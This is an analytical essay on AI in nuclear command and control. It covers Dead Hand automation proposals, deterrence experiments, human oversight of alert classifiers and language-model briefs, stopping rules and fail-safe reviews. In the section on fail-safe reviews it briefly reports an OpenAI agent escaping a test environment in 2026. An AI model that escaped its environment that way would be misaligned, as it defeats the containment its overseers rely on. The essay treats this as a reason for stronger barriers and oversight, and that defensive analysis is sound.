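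|---|---|
| Andrian Danilevich, retired general | The Soviet Union explored the idea and stopped, because it was too dangerous and unreliable |
| Surikov, whose team designed a trigger | Two superiors approved it, but the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Akhromeev, rejected it |
| Several other interviewees | The military deployed it, to be switched on only in a crisis |
| Internal Communist Party document, 1985 | An official complains that a proposal for fully automated retaliation is getting too little attention |
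| Victor Khalin, retired general who worked on a later upgrade | The upgraded command post can work in both "automated" and "automatic" mode |

The 1985 document is the best evidence that no automatic system was in operation then, because its author was arguing for one and had no reason to deny that one existed. Podvig's account has changed. In 2006, he wrote on Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces that the Soviet Union never built the automatic version. In 2026, he wrote that the system could already work automatically in the 1980s, although the military did not operate it that way.

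The command post that Khalin described is a bunker inside a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) uses a collection of more than two million procurement documents to show that Russia greatly expanded the bunker between 2018 and 2024, with enough steel for three Eiffel Towers. Podvig accepts that the upgrade was large but rejects the word "reactivated", because a chronology of the site shows that it never closed. Orders for steel and cable also cannot show who or what would trigger a launch.

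Podvig doubts that this last detail matters much. If an officer in a bunker has orders to turn a key when a red light comes on, a wire from the light to the key would do almost the same thing. He worries more about automation at the start of the sequence, where people assess early-warning data and decide whether to issue the preliminary command. The alert classifier would work at that stage. Unlike a wire, the officer could still hesitate, but by then the sensors would have registered nuclear explosions and the leadership would have stopped answering, which is much stronger evidence than a warning team has.

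### Lowther and McGiffin's proposal

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther, a specialist in deterrence, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel, want the United States to consider automating more than the Soviet Union did. They begin with "attack-time compression", the concern that new weapons could leave far less warning than an ICBM's half-hour flight. They quote an engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles might escape detection for much of their flight.

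They see three conventional ways out, and find drawbacks in each:

- **Absorb a first strike and then respond.** This would require forces that are harder to destroy, such as ICBMs on trucks or trains, and would mean accepting many American deaths.
- **Strike first.** The president would attack when intelligence showed that an enemy was about to.
- **Threaten the enemy with equally short warning.** Missiles near its borders might push it towards arms control.

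Their fourth option is an AI that detects an attack, chooses one of the responses the president has already approved, and directs the forces to carry it out. They acknowledge that AI has many failures and cannot learn nuclear war through repeated play, as a program can learn Go. They say their main concern is the shrinking decision time, not whether the government picks this solution.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) gives more detail on how such a system would work. After an election, the new president would review possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would authorise that response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary about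 the switch. Several algorithms of different designs would have to agree before any assessment went forward, and people would step in if the algorithms disagreed.

The peacetime session is a good idea because it would give presidents practice they now lack and let them make their choices without a deadline. It needs neither AI nor an automatic mode, so a government could adopt it now. Ideally, the options would include waiting.

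The automatic mode is much harder to defend. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, summed up the first version as giving AI control over the launch button. Lowther and McGiffin say their later design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority" because the president has chosen the responses. But in automatic mode, the software would still decide whether an attack was happening. Computers got this wrong in 1979 and 1980, and people with separate information corrected them.

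Requiring the algorithms to agree helps less than it seems to, because algorithms that read the same faulty data can all be wrong together. Even if their errors were independent, at least one of three algorithms would miss about 3 percent of real attacks if each missed 1 percent. When the algorithms disagreed, the decision would go back to people who, according to Lowther and McGiffin, do not have enough time.

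A faster response would also not save the Americans whose deaths count against their first alternative, because retaliation does not intercept missiles. If the sensors miss a stealthy missile, the AI cannot respond to it. Automation could make retaliation after a detected attack more certain, but surviving submarines already provide much of that certainty, and better-protected command posts could provide more.

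### Why a less controllable system can be a better threat

Lowther and McGiffin would tell the adversary about the automatic mode to deter an attack. The Soviet official who complained in 1985 also wanted to notify the adversary. Both proposals use an idea associated with the economist Thomas Schelling. In a game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, that driver can no longer swerve, so the other must swerve to avoid a crash.

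Nuclear threats against another nuclear power are hard to believe because carrying them out would be suicidal, and a leader could always decide not to. A machine that launches automatically when set conditions are met removes that choice, which can make the threat more believable. A government might therefore want automation even if it thought the machine would make more mistakes than people. The fear of an accident could also make an opponent more cautious.

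*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested this idea with three experiments in Britain. Participants imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. They then read that Putin had explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. In some versions people would decide whether to launch, and in others an AI would launch automatically.

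| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament (MPs), October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Explicit threats each person read | One | One | Both |
| The text stressed that a computer, not Putin, had the final say | Yes | No | No |
| Automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use | Yes, by 12 points | Yes | No clear effect (39.1% against 38.5%) |
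| Automation reduced support for defying the threat | Yes | No clear effect | Yes, by about 9 points |
| Automation raised the perceived risk of an accident | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | No clear effect |

Making the threat explicit had more consistent effects than automating it. In the first study, the share of people who thought nuclear use was likely rose from 35 percent after the vague warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat, and support for defying Putin fell from 54 to 45 percent.

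The results for automation only partly fit the theory that automated threats make people more willing to back down by being more believable. In the second study, people found the automated threat more believable but were not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down, even though they did not find the threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or thought that an automated threat would give them a better excuse in front of voters. Both explanations are possible, but neither was part of the original prediction.

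The effect on MPs was also small, at 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Because each MP read both threats, the comparison may have prompted some to treat the automated one as worse. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was on. A real government would have trouble establishing that, and might suspect that Putin had kept a way to switch it off. The experiments are fair evidence that some people would take an automated threat more seriously, but weak evidence about how a cabinet would behave.

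In an August 2026 article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz say that automated threats "were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down". This simplifies their data, since the MPs did not find the automated threats more credible. But the article's warning does not depend on greater credibility. Perimeter and the proposal by Lowther and McGiffin are meant to deter a nuclear attack, whereas a government could use the same technology to shield an invasion.

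Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. The steering-wheel story illustrates the danger, since the drivers crash if both throw away their wheels. A false alarm would also trigger a launch, which the threat was never meant to produce. A government may want such a system for reasons other than better error rates, so showing that the machine is unreliable would not necessarily discourage a leader who wanted it to be frightening.

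### Who answers for the decision

Some people would reject automatic launch even if the machine made fewer mistakes. Schwartz and Horowitz quote Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who see many uses for AI in nuclear policy but insist that "accountable humans" must make the moral judgment to use nuclear weapons. On this view, a decision to kill millions of people must belong to someone who can understand the reasons for and against it and whom others can blame, which rules out a machine, however accurate it is.

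Keeping people in charge so that somebody can be held responsible could lead to more deaths if a machine would make fewer mistakes. Suppose that over ten years, people would have a 2 in 1,000 chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake, a machine would have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and the war would kill 100 million people. Keeping people in charge would then cause an expected 100,000 more deaths. It is hard to believe that having somebody to blame is worth that many lives, especially as that person might be dead and there might be no court left to try them.

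Those numbers are not known, and years without a false alarm would not establish a rate as low as 1 in 1,000 per decade. If the numbers were known, the reply would be right, at least for mistaken launches. It is a good answer to the claim that accuracy could never matter, but it does not justify handing over the decision now.

It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a mistake. If an attack is real and the missiles cannot be stopped, a president might still decide not to retaliate, because killing millions of people in the other country would save nobody at home. Someone who cares most about deterrence would call this a failure, and an automatic system would treat it as one. Others would call it the right decision. Somebody would have to decide whether it is a mistake, and take responsibility for that judgment, before engineers could count the machine's errors.

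The person answerable for a nuclear response could be a president who chose it in advance, as Lowther and McGiffin propose. Requiring an answerable person therefore rules out automation only if that person must also judge the actual attack, not just a list of imagined ones. There is a good case for requiring this, because a president choosing in peacetime cannot know what the warning will look like, what led to the crisis or whether the other side is trying to stop. But that case rests partly on the claim that judging the actual attack leads to better decisions, which evidence could in principle weaken.

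Cox and Williams argue from responsibility in the passage that Schwartz and Horowitz quote, as does Shanahan when he treats the launch decision as a human duty. These arguments would hold even if leaders judged badly, so they are not open to the criticism of trusting human judgment too readily. That criticism does apply to Shanahan's other reason, about what machines cannot replicate, and to Lin's appeal to human wisdom and mercy, because both depend on how people perform. Rautenbach's warnings concern how machines fail, so they do not need the argument from responsibility.

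The argument from responsibility applies to the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much less of the chain than its supporters sometimes need it to cover. Official pledges of human control are compatible with the argument. It gives little reason to reject an alert classifier whose output a team checks, or a language model that summarises reports, because people would still make the decision and answer for it. Critics who want to keep AI out of those tasks have to show that AI would make people's decisions worse.

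## Dividing the work and checking it over time

AI can make people's decisions better or worse, depending partly on whether the person or the AI judges first and what happens when their judgments differ. A government could give the same alert classifier any of three roles, or not use it.

| Arrangement | What happens | Error it can reduce | Error it can add | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
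| AI as adviser | The team sees the classifier's rating beside the data, then reports | Both, if the rating is better than the team's own judgment | Both, if the team accepts wrong ratings or stops looking at the data | The team accepts planted errors as readily as correct ratings |
| AI as second opinion | The team and the classifier judge separately, and either can raise an alarm | Missed attacks | False alarms, and delay while someone settles disagreements | As disagreements, unless both make the same mistake |
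| AI that only questions alarms | When the team reports a launch, the classifier may argue that it is false | False alarms | Missed attacks | Barely at all in peacetime, when nearly every alarm it questions really is false |
| No AI | The team works with its present software | None | None, but today's errors remain | As now: false alarms come to light, and the missed-attack rate stays unknown |

An example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a team working alone misses 5 percent of launches and reports 2 percent of harmless alerts as launches. Suppose also that the classifier misses 4 percent of launches and gives false alarms on 1 percent of harmless alerts, and that its mistakes are independent of the team's.

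| Arrangement | Missed launches | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 2% |
| Adviser, and the team always accepts the rating | 4% | 1% |
| Second opinion | 0.2% | 3% |
| Questioning, and the team withdraws every alarm the AI questions | 8.8% | 0.02% |
| Questioning, and the team withdraws 80% of the false alarms it questions and 20% of the real ones | 5.8% | 0.4% |

The adviser does well here only because the classifier is better than the team. If a new type of missile raised the classifier's miss rate to 50 percent, a team that always accepted its ratings would also miss half the launches. With a second opinion, the two would together miss 2.5 percent, provided the team still recognised the missile as well as before.

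The second opinion would also create disagreements that someone would have to settle within three minutes. At ten harmless alerts a day, the team and the classifier would disagree about twice a week. If an unsettled disagreement counted as medium confidence, it would start the emergency conference that notifies the president.

The language model could have the same roles. It could write the crisis brief, list what an officer's brief leaves out, or only challenge the threats that an officer's brief reports.

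Keeping AI out entirely is difficult. In a paper in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Austin Long of MIT writes that an American intelligence agency already uses machine learning for much of its initial processing of satellite images. A staff officer who writes a brief without AI may therefore still be summarising AI output.

### AI that argues for restraint

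Sankaran proposed the questioning role in 2019. He distinguishes two kinds of stress on people who handle nuclear warnings. One comes from too much information and too little time, which he thinks the existing warning system already deals with fairly well. The other is the fear of starting a nuclear war by mistake, which his algorithm would address.

His examples include Petrov and Leonard Perroots, an American general who in 1983 recommended against raising US readiness when parts of the Soviet forces went on unusual alert during a NATO exercise. A presidential advisory board later called Perroots's decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

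The Perroots case supports the proposal less well. The Soviet alert was real, so he was not dismissing a false alarm, and he did not know what the alert meant. The algorithm Sankaran suggests, trained on past sensor failures, would have given him little help.

Sankaran does not discuss how an adversary might exploit such an algorithm. An attacker could try to trigger false reassurance by making a real attack resemble a known false alarm. It could launch when the sun was in the position that caused the Soviet satellite's false alarm in 1983, or announce a space launch as cover. The causes of several famous false alarms are public, so an attacker would know what to imitate.

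Such a deception would be hard to do well, since the attacker would also have to fool the team and, some minutes later, the radars. If it succeeded, it would do the most damage to a country whose missiles could not survive an attack.

A government that wanted an algorithm to question launch warnings could have it rely only on evidence that an enemy would find hard to fake, such as a working radar that shows nothing. Testers should also feed the algorithm recordings of real launches and count how many it questions.

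### Procedures, and the evidence for them

A common proposal is that people record their own judgment before they see the machine's. This should make it harder for a wrong rating to shape how they read the data, and it leaves a record of who was right. The aircraft experiments with cadets and the public cannot show whether this works, because every participant answered first, leaving no comparison group. Answering first may also make people defend a wrong answer, so the joint test of the classifier includes both orders.

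Keeping sources of evidence separate has better support. In 1979 and 1980, officers recognised that attack warnings were false because they had data that had not passed through the faulty equipment. Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI*, an article on the work of former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, points out that people who get all their data from a machine cannot independently check it. Both examples therefore let users check the original data or reports.

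The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) adds that decision-makers must, at a minimum, know which assessments came from AI, be able to challenge the assumptions and confidence levels behind them, and have the time and authority to disregard them.

Drills should include planted machine errors. In the student experiment on imaginary Korean crises, participants followed wrong advice less often if the adviser had already failed once. This result is encouraging, but the groups were small and nobody tested whether the effect lasts.

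Drills should also include correct advice that people do not want to hear, such as a "launch" rating on a quiet morning. Otherwise, a team could pass every drill by distrusting the machine. The student experiment cannot show whether such practice helps, because it tested only wrong advice in its decisive crisis.

Planted errors can cause false alarms. Test data caused the alarm of November 1979, and the Hawaii alert began as a drill. Drills that use planted errors should therefore run on a copy of the system that is not connected to the live one.

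Reminding people to stay alert is probably a poor substitute for practice. In 2016, the driver in the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot had ignored several alerts to keep both hands on the wheel, according to Kahn and colleagues. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and other controls. The regulator opened an investigation into that update four months later.

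Officers also need to be able to disagree with the machine without penalty. If they are penalized for wrongly overruling it but not for wrongly accepting its advice, agreeing is the safest choice for their careers. The protection must therefore cover honest disagreements that turn out to be mistaken. A government could also require reports up the chain of command to include an officer's dissent alongside the machine's rating.

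Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which an institution believed its software over its people. The British Post Office had 736 sub-postmasters wrongly prosecuted because a faulty accounting system, which was not AI, made it look as if they had stolen money. The case shows the harm of punishing people whom the software contradicts, but not how much protecting dissent would improve a warning team's error rates.

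### When to stop using the machine

Before a government deploys a system, it should decide what failure rate would make it stop using the system. Suppose it approved the classifier with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent and expects 300 harmless alerts a month. It would then expect about three false alarms a month, and might suspend the classifier after any month with eight or more.

If the rate were still 1 percent, chance alone would trigger the rule about once in seven years. If the rate had tripled, the rule would trigger in about two months out of three. A lower limit would catch the problem sooner but cause more needless suspensions.

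Missed launches are harder to count because someone has to discover each one through another source, such as radar or an announcement. Real launches are also rarer than harmless alerts, so a rise in the miss rate could go unnoticed for much longer.

An order to stop using an automated system does not always work. According to Breaking Defense, after a Patriot battery shot down a British jet in 2003, the US Army ordered the batteries out of automatic mode. One unit misunderstood an order and switched automatic mode back on, and an American pilot died. A stopping rule therefore needs someone to check that the system is off.

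Suddenly suspending the classifier can also be dangerous. The same article describes Air France flight 447, which crashed, killing all 228 people aboard, after a sensor fault switched off the autopilot and returned control to pilots who were not ready for it. Unless the classifier is plainly broken, it would be safer to suspend it between alerts than during one. Teams would also need regular shifts without it to keep in practice.

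The Federation of American Scientists also recommends "firebreaks" against function creep, in which a tool introduced for a minor task gradually takes over a more dangerous one. A program approved to summarise reports should not begin listing nuclear options without a new review, tests and permission.

### Safety targets instead of "human in the loop"

This kind of stopping rule cannot work for an accidental nuclear launch, the failure that matters most, because nobody can wait for several to happen. Saltini and Pan (2024) propose in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* to calculate the risk of such a launch in advance and keep it below a fixed limit.

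Saltini and Pan take the regulation of nuclear power as their model. American regulators once mainly prescribed particular safety features but later began to set required results. By 1986 they had a benchmark that a reactor should have less than a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of a large radioactive release. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest a general goal that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, and a measurable objective, such as keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 per year.

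To check a system against the objective, analysts would draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Saltini and Pan's example begins with an AI that invents threat data. Illustrative numbers show how the calculation works:

1. The AI invents a convincing threat once every ten years (0.1 a year).
2. Other systems fail to correct it 1 time in 100.
3. Operators who check the source data fail to notice 1 time in 10.
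4. The leader orders a launch 1 time in 100.

Multiplying these gives 1 in 1,000,000 a year, ten times the limit. If the operators saw only data that the other systems had already processed, they might miss everything those systems missed. The risk would then be 1 in 100,000 a year, even though there is a human in the loop in both cases.

Both designs satisfy a rule that a person must approve a launch, but the calculation shows that one is ten times as dangerous as the other. Saltini and Pan conclude that without such a threshold, pledges of human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety".

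The number itself, 1 in 10,000,000 a year, is much harder to defend. By the rule of three, it would take 30 million years without an accidental launch to show from experience that the risk was below that limit. Calculations cannot replace that experience if their inputs are guesses. Barrett and colleagues' estimate of the yearly risk of a launch caused by a false alarm averaged 2 percent, or 200,000 times the limit, and even the bottom of their lowest range was 100 times the limit. Either the risk under today's arrangements is far above the limit, or the estimates are too crude to tell whether it is.

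Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods deal poorly with human and organisational failings, that regulators therefore still require layers of backup, and that countries may find they cannot quantify the risk with confidence. They think the attempt would still be worthwhile because it would show that pledges of human control are inadequate.

The target also covers only the "never" side of the always/never requirement, so a system that could never launch would meet it perfectly. The main danger from the language model is that a leader starts a war on purpose after reading a misleading brief, and the target might not count such a war.

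Assessing whether AI increases the risk is more practical than calculating the total risk. Analysts could compare the same event tree with and without AI. Many of the uncertain inputs, such as how often a leader would act on a false warning, would be similar in both versions and cancel out. They would cancel only partly, because a leader might trust an AI's warning more.

### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to prevent accidental or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews* cites safeguards such as coded locks on weapons and the rule that no one can launch or detonate a weapon alone. In 2022, Congress required a new American review, which ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress.

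In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, September 2026), Isabelle Williams calls for a new generation of fail-safe reviews that account for AI. She argues that three assumptions behind older reviews may no longer hold: that systems behave largely as designed, that human judgment remains central, and that reviewers can test the technology adequately. She also considers the debate about keeping a human in the loop too narrow, because AI used for intelligence analysis or targeting can influence how leaders see a threat without being part of the command system.

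The European Leadership Network suggests that these reviews test whether someone could corrupt the AI's data or outputs, whether responsibility remains clearly assigned, and whether people can still interrupt an automated process. It wants states to repeat the reviews as the technology changes. It also cites an OpenAI agent that escaped a test environment in 2026 as a reason to build barriers between an AI and anything outside its assigned role.

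Reviews are easier to arrange than treaties because each country can carry out its own without negotiating. They could also cover human and organisational failings that an event tree leaves out. But a review's value depends on its independence and the questions it covers. Reviewers who did not ask for error rates could approve a classifier because it had a human in the loop. They could instead base their judgement on the measurements described in the preceding sections.

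### What secrecy hides

Outsiders cannot establish how much AI the United States now uses in nuclear operations. In March 2026, the head of Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Three months later, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although work continued in areas such as cybersecurity. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* goes further, saying that militaries are not spending money on integrating AI into nuclear decisions.

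These accounts could all be true, since Strategic Command could use AI heavily to analyse data without using it to recommend launches. But an assessor needs to know where analysis ends and advice begins, and the public statements do not make that clear.

Checking a rival's systems is harder than checking one's own. In its report to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Russia said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*. Saltini and Pan point out that there is no simple way to verify such pledges. A target of 1 in 10,000,000 would be no easier to verify.

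Publishing test results would help outsiders but could also show an attacker which conditions confuse the classifier. A government could more safely publish its methods: which kinds of error it measures, how often it runs drills with planted errors, and that it has a stopping rule. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that standards and testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, so an agreement could refer to them more easily than to classified programmes. A rival would still have to trust that the government had used those methods on the real system.

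A policy brief from the European Leadership Network (2025) warns that Russia and China might not respond in kind if the Western nuclear powers revealed more about nuclear safety.

Rivals can adopt some measures without disclosing how their classifiers work. The European Leadership Network recommends regular tests of crisis hotlines, advance notice of exercises that involve autonomous systems, and agreed procedures for reporting AI incidents. These would give a government someone to call when it could not tell a malfunction from an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that American and Chinese experts have urged both governments to prepare for such a case, in which an AI interferes with a nuclear command network and leaves minutes to decide who is responsible.

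Unofficial talks continue. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *NTI-Led Delegation Advances U.S.-China Nuclear Fail-Safe Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that former American officials and Chinese experts met in Beijing in November 2026 and worked on shared principles for fail-safe reviews. Such principles would make two countries' reviews easier to compare, but would not let either country read the other's findings.

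Secrecy is less of an obstacle within a government, where independent evaluators with security clearances could see the error rates, rerun the tests and report to legislators. An assessor without even that access has no basis for approving a system.

### Assessment sheet: the alert classifier

| Step | Evidence available | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A specification. The projects that Agahi describes show that the US military wants similar software | Whether any such classifier is in service |
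| People | Staff identified every known false missile warning before a president had to decide | Today's false-alarm rate, and any missed-attack rate |
| Machine | Tests of other detectors, whose error rates often changed greatly in new conditions | Both error rates on missile-warning data, on missile types kept out of training and under deliberate deception |
| Together | Experiments with cadets, volunteers and radiologists | A joint test with real warning teams and a three-minute limit |
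| Meaning of an alarm | A lone alarm on a quiet day is almost certainly false | How often the classifier and the radars would give false alarms together |
| Cost of errors | Submarines limit what the United States would lose by missing a launch | The balance between the two errors that commanders would choose |
| Checks over time | Good historical support for separate evidence channels | Trials in warning centres of recording judgments first, planted errors and protected dissent |

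**Provisional judgment:** test it, but do not let it influence live warnings yet.

Long is more optimistic, writing in his paper for the Federation of American Scientists that the risk of an AI false alarm is "likely modest" compared with the risk from today's partly automated assessment. He may be right, but he gives no error rates for either kind of assessment. Participants in the Federation's February 2026 roundtable thought that using AI to combine early-warning data could increase the risk of an accident.

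The classifier could first rate real alerts while the teams work without seeing its output. With ten harmless alerts a day, if it raised no false alarms in a year, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate in peacetime conditions would be about 0.08 percent. Test launches during the year would give a rougher estimate of its miss rate.

If the classifier did well, and a joint test showed that teams using it missed fewer launches without raising more false alarms, the safest way to introduce it would be as a second opinion. Teams would record their own judgment first, the classifier could never remove an alert from the screen, and the radar data would stay separate. A country with few missiles and no radars would need a separate assessment, because missed launches and false alarms would both harm it more.

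### Assessment sheet: the language model

| Step | Evidence available | Evidence missing |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A specification: a two-page summary and a list of options, with one hour allowed | Whether any government uses a language model this way |
| People | Experiments in which the options on a page changed what people chose | How often staff officers invent or omit threats in a brief |
| Machine | Crisis games and a benchmark in which answers changed with repetition, the country, the language and the scenario | Tests of summaries against planted facts, and reruns of the main crisis games on current models |
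| Together | People with generative AI did better on average than people alone, but worse than the better of the two | Whether advisers with an hour would notice that a brief omits a threat |
| Cost of errors | Recommended options have no answer key, but some faults in a list can be counted | How much a misleading brief would change a leader's decision |
| Checks over time | A summary's references can be followed to the original reports | A failure rate at which a government would stop using the model |

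**Provisional judgment:** try the summary in exercises, and do not let the model write the first list of options.

The case for AI advice is strongest when time is shortest. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* argues that a president with only minutes might weigh the options with more care and nuance with AI support than without it. But it accepts that experienced human advisers with hours or days might do better still. The specified model has an hour and is an alternative to staff officers, so this argument supports it less than it would support a tool for the half-hour sequence.

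Long describes a series of small steps from the president's current paper handbook to an AI adviser: the same information on a tablet, then links to databases, then information the president did not know to ask for, and then recommended actions. He thinks each step could be reasonable but probably adds risk. The summary is nearer the start of this series, and the list of options is nearer the end.

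The exercises could use the test with planted facts, in which officers and the model summarise the same file. The file should include convincing fakes. A commentary from the Irregular Warfare Center reports that AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread online during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. A model that repeated such a clip as fact would present a threat that did not exist.

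If the model left out fewer real threats than the officers did and invented no more than they did, it could serve as a second opinion in a real crisis. The officer would write the brief, and the model would then list anything missing from it, with references that advisers could check.

People should list the options, including waiting, before the model suggests any. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* warns of commanders under pressure who receive algorithm-generated menus of options. If the model could only add to a list that people had written, it could still suggest something they had overlooked, but it could not remove waiting from the list.
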